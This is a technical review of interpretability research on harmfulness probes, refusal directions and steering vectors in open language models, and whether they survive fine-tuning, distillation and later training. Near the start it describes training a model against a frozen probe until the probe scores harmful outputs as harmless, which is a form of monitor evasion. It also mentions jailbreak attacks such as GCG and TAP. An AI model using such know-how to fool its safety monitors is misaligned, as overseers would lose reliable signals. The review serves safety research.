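*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies fine-tuning that rewards a model for moving its activations across a probe's threshold, which ordinary fine-tuning does not specifically do. The researchers began with two models that readily answered harmful requests, one based on Llama 3 8B and the other on Mistral 7B. They trained each model to produce responses whose activations a harmfulness probe would score as harmless, and penalized it for drifting too far from the original model on ordinary text. In some runs they froze the probe, and in others they updated it after every training step.

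Training against a frozen probe failed. The probe soon scored the responses as harmless, but a separate judge still rated their harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless responses had shifted together until both lay on the harmless side of the probe's fixed threshold. They remained separable, so a new threshold or a refitted probe could still tell them apart.

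Updating the probe reduced harmful answers, but at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints were explicit refusals. More often, the models treated the request as one for something innocent, such as a recipe, or produced disrupted text.

After this training, refitted probes still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, close to the 0.88–0.89 of the starting models. The updated probes had turned by as much as 90 degrees from their starting direction. The original probe might still be of some use, because two perpendicular directions can both separate the same classes, but the paper reports no test of it on the models trained against updated probes.

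Another difference is that this experiment's probes scored the response tokens, while Cao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues read the input before the response began. Nobody should train a model on a frozen monitor's score and then trust that score. Good results from a refitted probe would not show that the frozen monitor had failed.

### The direction can turn while refusals increase

A drop in retention does not always mean that a model refuses less. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They compared four versions of the training:

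- the tasks alone;
- the tasks plus 500 replay examples, in which 350 harmful requests had refusals as answers and 150 harmless ones had helpful answers;
- the tasks plus distillation, which trained the model to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same 500 examples;
- the tasks with both replay answers and distillation.

After each task they refitted the refusal direction at the same layer and token, and recorded its length and its angle to the original. A frozen direction detects only the part of the new difference between the classes that lies along the old direction:

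share of the old gap = (new length / old length) × cos θ

The table applies this formula to their averages over three task orders. The last column gives the share of refusals that disappeared when they projected out each model's own refitted direction.

| Model and training | Harmful requests complied with (%) | Angle to the old direction | Length, share of original | Gap along the old direction, share of original | Refusals that depended on the model's own direction |
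|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | – | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Tasks alone | 69.6 | 43° | 72% | 53% | Too few refusals |
| With replay answers | 1.0 | 44° | 84% | 61% | 19% |
| With distillation | 46.7 | 13° | 101% | 99% | 32% |
| With both | 7.1 | 16° | 99% | 95% | 30% |
| Llama, original | 5.8 | – | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Tasks alone | 38.3 | 27° | 88% | 78% | 65% |
| With replay answers | 1.2 | 34° | 91% | 75% | 6% |
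| With distillation | 4.9 | 6° | 101% | 100% | 71% |
| With both | 1.4 | 7° | 100% | 99% | 54% |

Training on the tasks alone raised compliance and shrank the gap along the old direction, much as in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The gap fell to 53% in Mistral and 78% in Llama. It may have shrunk less in Llama partly because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado read Mistral at the template's last token but Llama at the first template token after the request. Mistral's direction turned by 43 degrees, compared with at most 19 degrees after 4-bit quantization in the previous section.

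Training with replay answers turned the direction just as far but had the opposite effect on behaviour. On a separate set of 60 harmful prompts, Mistral refused 15% after training on the tasks alone and 99% after training with replay answers. Along a frozen direction, the gap between the classes was similar in both models, at 53% of the original after training on the tasks alone and 61% with replay answers. In Llama, the model that refused more had the slightly smaller gap.

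The close link that Cao and colleagues found between retention and compliance may therefore hold only for fine-tuning on harmless data without safety examples. One possible reason is that replay moved both classes towards refusal, which would leave the gap between them unchanged. Consistent with this, Mistral refused 66% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 13%. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not report where each class lay along the direction, so this explanation remains a guess.

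Distillation kept the refusal direction close to the original but left the original model's faults in place. Mistral still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, almost as many as before distillation. A high cosine similarity between the old and new directions is therefore a sign that the model has changed little, which is reassuring only if the original model was safe.

### Can the old vector still make the model refuse?

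None of these studies took the refusal direction from an original model, added it to a model weakened by harmless fine-tuning and compared it with a refitted direction. The geometry gives a rough idea of what to expect. In Mistral, the original difference of means had a length of 2.89, and training on the tasks alone turned the direction by 43 degrees and shortened it to 2.08. At a steering strength of 1, the old vector would push activations by

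2.89 × 0.737 = 2.13

along the new direction, almost exactly the new distance between the class means. It would also push them by 1.95 at right angles to it, with unknown effects. A copied vector could therefore still work, but it would disturb the model more than a refitted one. The calculation also assumes that the later layers respond to the same activation as they did before.

Lee and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, on models that had lost refusal through harmful fine-tuning. Adding the original refusal direction back had an effect on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B but did not restore normal behaviour in either. On Llama, it raised refusals to at most 37%, compared with 92% before the fine-tuning. On Qwen, one setting raised refusals to 98% but also made the model refuse 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

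Replacing the model's whole activation worked much better. When Lee and colleagues substituted the original model's activations at a single, sufficiently deep layer, refusal returned to nearly its old level. The later layers could evidently still produce a refusal given the right input. On OLMo-2-13B, a single direction fitted to the difference between the two models' activations accounted for 89–100% of this recovery. On Llama it accounted for 0–39%, so whether one vector is enough may depend on the model. These figures come from only four fine-tuned models and 40 prompts.

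Fine-tuning can also change which layer is best for steering. Lee and colleagues repeated the harmful fine-tuning with the layers up to the recovery depth frozen, and the models still lost refusal. Replacing activations then worked only at later layers than before. Steering at the original model's best layer might therefore give a weak result even if the direction is still valid.

Refitting the direction does not guarantee that it controls refusal. In the original Llama-3-8B, 69% of refusals depended on the refusal direction, compared with 65% after training on the tasks alone. After training with replay answers, the model refused all 60 test prompts, but projecting out its refitted direction removed only 6% of those refusals. The refitted direction still separated the prompts used to compute it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado searched only one layer, so refusal may have come to depend on a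 different direction or layer.

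## Does a direction learned on a base model work on its chat and reasoning successors?

A probe learned on a base model usually ranks requests about as well on the chat and reasoning models trained from it, although it may raise more false alarms. Steering vectors transfer less predictably. In one set of tests on related models, most vectors kept between 5% and 94% of their benefit, and one made the target model worse.

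The fine-tunes in the previous section started from finished chat models, and most received only brief further training. Turning a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a chat or reasoning model takes far more training.

### Why a successor keeps its parent's coordinates

A successor's training starts from the parent's weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. Rotating the residual stream as in the opening section does not change the loss. In plain gradient descent, each step is at right angles to any small change that leaves the loss the same, so training doesn't push the weights towards such a rotation. This is only roughly true of Adam and similar algorithms. Still, nearly all coordinates stayed in the same positions in the further-trained models that Sweeney examined.

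The new training data can still move activations within those coordinates, and how far depends on the kind of training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos first looked at models that other researchers had trained from a base model using only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it generates itself. For a given prompt, these models' activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and a frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main experiment because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

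Distillation is a harder test because the student learns from text generated by a different model. DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models by training existing base models on 800,000 samples curated with its much larger R1 model. Most of Cao and colleagues' fine-tunes were trained on only 1,600 examples. The distilled models' activations had average cosine similarities of 0.79–0.96 with those of their base models.

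### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, the DeepSeek distillation and the developer's own chat model. The training prompts came from XSTest, whose safe prompts include questions such as how to kill a Python process. The probe uses one layer's activations, averaged over the prompt's last eight tokens. He divided the prompts into eight groups by type of wording, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, so that the probe could not just rely on wording from its training prompts.

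A second test used OR-Bench prompts that were absent from the probes' training data. The benchmark's moderation process had classified 1,319 of them as harmless, although they sound harmful, and 655 as toxic.

| Base model | Successor | Angle between old and new direction | XSTest: AUROC on base model | XSTest: change on successor | OR-Bench: AUROC on base model | OR-Bench: change on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
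| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 35° | 0.878 | −0.003 | 0.747 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 34° | 0.878 | −0.006 | 0.747 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35° | 0.908 | −0.011 | 0.669 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24° | 0.908 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31° | 0.899 | +0.003 | 0.702 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17° | 0.899 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.053 |
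| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 31° | 0.931 | +0.010 | 0.840 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17° | 0.931 | +0.006 | 0.840 | +0.011 |

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17–35 degrees, but the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The angle did not predict the size of the change in AUROC. Some loss is still possible, because the XSTest intervals for the distilled models allow a drop of up to 0.045. Those intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the eight training sets overlap.

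Comparing each successor with its base model also slightly overstates how well the frozen probe transfers, because the two classes are easier to separate in the successors. On XSTest, a refitted probe scored 0.006–0.033 higher than the frozen one. On OR-Bench, it scored up to 0.06 higher, but on the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B the frozen probe scored 0.763 and the refitted one 0.735.

Distillation also rotates directions unrelated to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 of them from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they turned about as much as the safety direction. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every model family.

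### Why a probe can keep more than the cosine predicts

On the distilled models, frozen probes kept 88–98% of the refitted probes' class separation, more than the 82–86% that the cosines would predict if both classes spread equally in all directions.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the two class means differ by (4, 0) in the base model and by (4, 3) in the successor. The direction has turned by 37 degrees, so the cosine is 0.8. The frozen probe reads only the first coordinate. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the two vary independently, then

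frozen probe: d′ = 4
refitted probe: d′ = √(4² + 3²) = 5

The frozen probe keeps 4/5 of the separation, exactly the cosine. Now suppose that the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 in the successor. The refitted probe gains little from reading such a noisy coordinate:

refitted probe: d′ = √(4² + (3/3)²) = 4.1

The frozen probe now keeps 97% of the separation, although the angle is the same. A rotation therefore reduces a probe's separation only slightly if it mostly adds differences along noisy directions.

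This may not have happened in the distilled models. The average gap between the measured share and the cosine was only 6 to 16 percentage points, with intervals of at least 10 points either way. In the chat models, the share was above the cosine in two cases and below it in the other two. Even the largest loss, 12% of the separation, lowers an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90.

### How much of the signal is in the words?

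A probe is worth using only if it beats a classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos trained several such classifiers, and the best one, which counts short sequences of letters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes beat it by 0.15–0.20. On OR-Bench, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.640, and the probes beat it by between 0.03 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.20 (Qwen2.5-32B).

The probes also respond to requests that only sound dangerous. At their default thresholds, the base models' probes flagged 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of those harmless prompts, although their AUROC hardly changed. As with the fine-tunes in the previous section, the probes' ranking of prompts transferred better than their thresholds.

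As in Cao and colleagues' tests, thresholds also failed on new kinds of prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts on the base models. A transferred probe therefore needs a threshold set on the successor, using the kind of requests that model will receive.

XSTest may also be an unusually easy case for transfer. In Duan's tests, which covered LoRA fine-tunes as well as quantized copies, probes trained on XSTest lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for probes for personal information. Tsatsos's second prompt set also concerns harmful requests, so it doesn't test how well probes for other properties transfer. He also ran the chat models without their chat templates, which is not how people normally use them.

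### Probes for other properties

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked base versions of Gemma 2 and Yi-6B sensitive questions about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names, and trained probes to predict the models' numerical answers. Chat models often decline such questions, but when the chat versions did answer, the base models' probes often predicted their answers about as well as probes trained on the chat versions. Transfer was less reliable for political figures and invented names. In many of the cases where it failed, the chat model's own probe also did poorly, so the property may have been hard to read in either model.

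The clearest contrary result comes from Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They followed one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Each test prompt contained a list of paired items, then distracting text, then a question about which item was paired with a given one. A probe read the correct answer from the activation at the last token.

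The accuracy of the probe from the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4% during the training. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of that drop, with accuracy still falling to 79.2%. The evidence comes from a single training run, and its raw data and analysis scripts are not public.

This result does not necessarily conflict with Tsatsos's. Choosing one answer from 25 candidates is more fragile than ranking two classes, because a small shift in the scores can change which candidate comes first. But reinforcement learning left Tsatsos's preliminary models almost unchanged and made a frozen probe markedly less accurate here, so its use in training does not reliably indicate how much a model has changed.

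### Steering a base model with its chat version's vectors

An early test of steering went in the opposite direction, from chat model to base model. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, computed vectors for instructions such as writing in lowercase or answering in JSON, a data format. Each vector was the difference of means between prompts with and without the instruction. They set the steering strength separately for each activation x:

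α = z̄ − r̂ · x

Here r̂ is the unit vector, and z̄ is the average score along it for prompts that contain the instruction. Steering raises an activation's score to z̄ if it is lower, and leaves the activation unchanged if it already scores z̄.

Vectors from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B made the base versions follow format instructions more often, whether or not the prompt stated them. On the 2B model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors. A brevity vector from the 9B chat model shortened the base model's replies, and more so at higher strengths.

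Refitting a direction on the model to be steered is not always the best option. A chat model follows instructions better than its base model, so it may also represent instructions more clearly, and vectors learned on it would then be more accurate. Likewise, if one of the two models shows a behaviour only weakly, a vector learned on the other could be more accurate.

### A vector that works only in the successor

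Reasoning models often backtrack, writing a word like "Wait" and then trying another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that triggers this in DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same reasoning texts through the distilled model and the base model. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average activation about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking.

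The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. When Ward and colleagues added them to the distilled model, both made it backtrack more, with similar effects, but neither made the base model backtrack. A vector that fails to steer the source model may therefore still steer its successor, because later training may have linked a behaviour to a direction that already existed.

Steering the distilled model with the base model's vector reliably caused backtracking, but the same vector did not track backtracking cleanly when used as a probe. This evidence comes from a single pair of models. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though much less than the vector did.

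### How much of the benefit survives?

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured transfer between several versions of the same models. Instead of computing differences of means, they trained steering vectors for every layer by reinforcement learning on math problems and left the model's own weights unchanged. They then added one version's vectors to another version of the same size and calculated

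share kept = (score with the other model's vectors − score without vectors) / (score with its own vectors − score without vectors)

If a model scores 20 without vectors, 40 with its own and 35 with another model's, the share kept is 15/20, or 0.75.

| Target model | Vectors from the base model | Vectors from the chat model | Vectors from the math model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | Own | 0.38 | 0.32 |
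| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 0.94 | Own | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 0.36 | 0.21 | Own |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Own | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 0.55 | Own | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 0.32 | 0.05 | Own |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | Own | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.74 | Own | – |

Vectors from a base model kept 74% of their benefit on average in its chat version, but vectors from a chat model kept only 34% in the base model. Transfer between the chat and math versions was worst. Neither version was trained from the other, so they differ by two separate rounds of training.

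Different baselines may explain why the weak transfer from chat to base seems to contradict Stolfo and colleagues. They compared the chat model's vectors with simple differences of means from the base model. Sinii and colleagues compared them with vectors trained specifically to improve the base model, which are much harder to match.

Some of the transferred benefit may have little to do with reasoning. In the paper's single-model experiments, which sampled each word from the model's probabilities, trained vectors raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version from 11.7% to 25.8%. Always choosing the likeliest word raised it to 21.5% without any vector. Vectors that mainly make the output less random could therefore transfer well even if directions for reasoning did not. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, just starting each answer with "To" gave about three quarters of the gain from a vector trained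 at the last layer.

### Thousands of directions at once

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has its own direction, so moving an autoencoder between models tests thousands of directions at once. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own autoencoder. On this scale, 0% is the model's performance with those activations deleted. The gap was wider when measured on the activations, where the base model's autoencoder explained 60.9% of the variation, compared with 69.2% for the chat model's own.

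These figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start token. The transferred autoencoders reconstructed these activations badly. Training the Mistral autoencoder on 5 million more tokens fixed this, compared with the 800 million used in its original training.

Transfer also worked for Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed for the first version of Gemma 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions. A direction can therefore fail to transfer to a model's successor if later training changes the weights too much. When both sets of weights are public, comparing them is an easy way to spot this risk before testing the direction.

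Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six newer pairs from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving from ordinary text on the base model to conversations on the chat model increased the unexplained variation by 7–8%. The change of text added about 5% and the change of model only 2–3%.

Although the features survived, they often responded to different inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in each version, and only five were in both sets. They then used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Adding the approximation built from the chat model's features made the chat model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the one built from the base model's features made it refuse less than 5%. The base model's features also gave a less accurate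 approximation, with a cosine similarity to the true direction of 0.34 against 0.51, which may explain part of the difference.

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from chat models and found that their base models' activations already pointed along it for harmful requests, and much less for harmless ones. A base model can therefore provide a useful probe for harmful requests even if its harm-related features do not control refusal in the chat version.

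### Adjacent releases of one product

None of these experiments transferred a direction from one release of a chat model to the next in the same product line, a case many users face. The closest evidence is Sweeney's comparison of Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose coordinates barely matched. The results for base models and their successors therefore do not extend to every new release.

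## Can an old direction be written into a model's weights, and does the change last?

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can build a steering direction into them, so the model needs no extra code to add a vector at every token. In tests on five fine-tuned models, writing the original model's refusal direction into their weights generally reduced compliance with harmful requests. Later training leaves such edits almost intact, but the behaviour they produced can still disappear.

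### Why amplification fits into a weight matrix

In each layer, the attention step and the MLP both end by multiplying an internal vector z by a weight matrix W. The result, h = Wz, goes into the residual stream. Let d be a steering direction of length 1. To amplify it, take the part of h that lies along d and add a fraction a of it:

h′ = h + a d(dᵀh)

Here dᵀh is the dot product of d and h. Substituting Wz for h gives

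h′ = Wz + a d(dᵀWz) = (W + a ddᵀW)z

Replacing W with W + a ddᵀW once therefore has the same effect as amplifying the output along d at every token. The added matrix has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector, d.

For example, let d = (0.8, 0.6) and a = 0.5, and let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The edited matrix has the rows (2.64, 0.24) and (0.48, 1.18). For z = (1, 1), the output changes from (2, 1) to (2.88, 1.66). The output's component along d rises by half, from 2.2 to 3.3, and its component perpendicular to d stays the same.

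Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, derive this form from two requirements. The rank-one edit should change the output only along d, so its columns must be multiples of d. It should also act most on inputs for which W already produces a strong component along d, so its effect should be proportional to dᵀWz. Their method applies such edits to single attention heads and neurons, and skips those whose average output is only weakly related to d.

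Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv whatever the input, and no change to W can do that. A matrix always turns z = 0 into 0, and doubling z doubles the result, whereas αv is constant. A layer can absorb the vector only if it has a bias, a fixed vector b that it adds after the multiplication:

Wz + b + αv = Wz + (b + αv)

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as this kind of change to the bias. Llama models have no bias at these points, so someone would have to add one. The code in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) similarly adds a trainable vector to the output of each layer.

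A constant vector pushes every activation the same way, but amplification only strengthens what the layer already produces. If h has no component along d, amplification adds nothing, and if the component is negative, amplification pushes h further away from d.

### Writing the old refusal direction into a fine-tuned model

Chhabra and Khalili tried this repair on five pruned models, using the original model's refusal direction, and ran four tests on each. Compliance with harmful requests fell by 10–41% of its previous level in 16 of the 20 cases, stayed the same in three and rose slightly in one. Some of the starting rates were only a few percent, so the absolute reductions were often small.

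Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, extended the idea to fine-tuned models, which often refuse less than the originals even after harmless training. Their method, SPECTRA, limits the edit to the part of a matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests:

1. Run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and record the outputs of W at the response tokens.
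2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of these outputs. Put the leading ones into the columns of a matrix U. The projection Π = UUᵀ then keeps only the part of an output that lies within them.
3. Replace W with W + α r₁r₁ᵀΠW, where r₁ is the original model's refusal direction.

The matrix ΠW is a low-rank approximation of W, because its outputs can vary only along the chosen directions. Multiplying the edited matrix by an input shows what the edit does:

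h′ = h + (α r₁ᵀΠh) r₁ = h + β r₁

The edit is therefore equivalent to adding the refusal direction at a strength β that depends on the input.

Suppose r₁ = (0.8, 0.6), α = 0.1, and Π keeps only the first coordinate. A harmful request with the output (5, 1) gets a strength of 0.40, compared with 0.46 without Π. A harmless request with the output (0, 5) gets 0 instead of 0.30.

The proof does not show that β is close to zero for real harmless requests. Chhabra and colleagues expect it to be, because they built Π from harmful requests. But they kept between 51% and 76% of the full rank, so the subspace could also contain much of the harmless outputs. Without the restriction, the strength β would still depend on the input, because it would equal α r₁ᵀh. They report no false refusals for the unrestricted edit, so it is unclear how much the restriction helps.

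### Old or new direction, old or new layer?

The search for the refusal direction selected layer 14 and the last token of the prompt in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and layer 13 and the fifth-to-last token in a medical fine-tune of that model. Chhabra and colleagues used the unrestricted edit to write each direction into every layer of the medical model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with. The harder tests change how the model samples its words or add character strings found by GCG, an automated attack.

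| Direction | Layer | Plain requests | Altered sampling, chat template | Altered sampling, no template | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 0.0 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 31 |
| Old | New | 0.0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4 |
| Old | Old | 1.0 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 20 |
| New | New | 0.0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 25 |
| New | Old | 1.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 27 |
| New minus old | New | 3.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 4 |
| New minus old | Old | 1.0 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 18 |

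The old direction at the new layer did best overall, with the lowest or joint-lowest rate on three of the four tests. On the fourth, with altered sampling and the chat template, it did worse than both the new direction and no edit. Against GCG, the old direction's results depended heavily on the layer, even though the two layers are adjacent.

To explain the old direction's advantage, Chhabra and colleagues compared the original and medical models on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Fine-tuning had brought the two classes closer together along both directions. It had also reduced what layer 13 added along each direction on harmful prompts by about a quarter. Almost none of that loss came from the layer's own weights, so the edit makes up for signal lost from earlier layers.

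Both directions had weakened by similar amounts, so the weakening does not explain why the old one worked better. They differed in β, which at the last prompt token was much larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones for the old direction, but only slightly larger for the new one.

However, the comparison is confounded because the two directions differ in token position as well as in model. The old direction came from the last prompt token and the new one from four tokens earlier. A direction refitted on the medical model at the last token might have worked just as well, but Chhabra and colleagues did not write one into the weights.

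### Results on five fine-tunes

They then used the old direction at the new layer, with the low-rank restriction, in five fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with before and after the edit. TAP is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The last column gives the increase in the refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions, in percentage points.

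| Fine-tune | GCG | TAP | Harmful requests from the same field | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama, law | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama, finance | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma, medical | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma, finance | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

The gains were largest in Gemma and smallest in the Llama finance model, where two further tests showed no change and the drop on financial requests was two prompts out of 142. The Llama models had refused every plain harmful request before the edit, so only the harder tests could show an improvement. The Gemma finance model complied with 21% of plain harmful requests before the edit and none afterwards.

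These results may be somewhat optimistic because Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength and rank separately for each model, and the tuning curves they show use GCG, which is also one of the reported tests.

False refusals rose by only 0.2 points on average. However, the ordinary instructions did not sound harmful, so the test is weak evidence about harmless requests that do. Most scores on general ability benchmarks changed by at most 3.5 points, but the Gemma finance model's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 91% to 86%.

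In the same comparison, other steering methods increased false refusals far more, by 94 points for activation addition and 20 for Steer2Edit. A 94-point increase means the models refused almost everything, which suggests that the steering strength was badly chosen. Chhabra and colleagues do not show how much each of these methods reduced harmful answers, so the comparison does not match the methods on that reduction.

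They also report an increase of 7.5 points for ROSI, a method from *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025). ROSI adds the refusal direction in proportion to the average of the output's coordinates, not to the output's component along that direction. *Turning the Spell Around* reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, the original chat model rather than a fine-tune, answered 99.8% of harmless instructions after the edit, compared with 98.8% before.

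Abu Shairah and colleagues also swapped refusal directions between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have the same width but are not known to share starting weights. On their hardest test, the 14B model complied with 81% of harmful requests before editing, 44% after an edit using its own direction, and 35% after an edit using the 32B model's direction. This result is surprising if the two models were trained separately. However, they did not try a random vector in the same edit, so the drop to 35% may not be due to the 32B model's direction.

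### Does the steered behaviour survive further training?

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote directions into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights further. One edit amplified a direction for brevity, computed from prompts with and without an instruction to answer briefly. They trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 example answers and others with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that score highly under a separate model trained on preferences between answers.

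They measured durability with a preservation score:

preservation = (original length − length after training) / (original length − steered length)

A score of 1 means the model kept the full effect, and 0 means it returned to its original behaviour. A score above 1 means answers became even shorter during training. The table shows average answer lengths in tokens, on prompts that asked for a brief answer.

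| Model | Original | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | Preservation, supervised | After RLHF | Preservation, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |

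Brevity survived RLHF in every model. After supervised fine-tuning, it survived in the three Llama models but disappeared mostly in Qwen and completely in SOLAR. Qwen's score exaggerates a small change of about 10 tokens, because its answers were already short.

The score also includes any change in length that the training would have caused without the edit. RLHF alone shortened the unedited models' answers from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average. The edited models' answers were 44% shorter than those of the unedited models before RLHF and 38% shorter after it. The edit therefore lost a little of its effect, although the average preservation score was 1.03. Glass and colleagues report no such control for brevity after supervised fine-tuning, so SOLAR's edit may have stopped working, or the training may have made its answers longer regardless of the edit.

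In a second durability test, they made edits that weakened refusal and measured how much of it returned after further training. Preservation of the edit's effect averaged 0.98 after RLHF but only 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results ranged from 0.56 in Llama-3-8B to −0.04 in SOLAR. Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed refusal in most of the unedited models, so in the edited models it had counteracted the edit.

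A likely reason is that few training examples directly contradicted the brevity edit. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the supervised examples, or roughly 260, were refusals. They did not vary this share, so the link remains a hypothesis. The results also do not show that RLHF is gentler than supervised fine-tuning in general, because the supervised runs had more than twice as many steps and a learning rate at least as high.

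### An intact edit does not guarantee the behaviour

The obvious explanation for a lost behaviour would be that training had undone the edit. To check this, Glass and colleagues looked at dᵀW, which determines how much the matrix adds along the steering direction for any input. Their recovery ratio compares its length in the original, steered and fine-tuned models:

recovery = (|dᵀW_fine-tuned| − |dᵀW_steered|) / (|dᵀW_original| − |dᵀW_steered|)

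A ratio of 0 means the length is the same as just after the edit, and 1 means it has returned to its original value. The ratio never exceeded 0.02 and averaged 0.004.

A vector can keep its length while it turns, so they also measured the edit directly. Let E be the change made by the edit and U the change made by later training. The share of the edit that training reversed is

reversed share = −⟨U, E⟩ / |E|²

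where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. If training exactly undid the edit, U would be −E and the share would be 1. Across 20 runs, it was at most 0.79%. Training did change the matrices along the steering direction, and about 2.9 times as much as along a random one, but hardly in the way that would have undone the edit.

The original behaviour could return even if later training doesn't reverse the edit, because a layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights. Suppose an edit multiplies the output along d by 1.5, and later training changes earlier layers so that they supply only two thirds of the previous signal. The output then returns to its original level, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, although the edited matrix hasn't changed. Chhabra and colleagues found that the refusal signal in the medical model had weakened in the same way before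 it reached the layer they edited.

Glass and colleagues suspect that the behaviour returned in their models because other pathways took over, but they did not trace how it happened. If they are right, steering along the same direction again might not work, though they did not test this.

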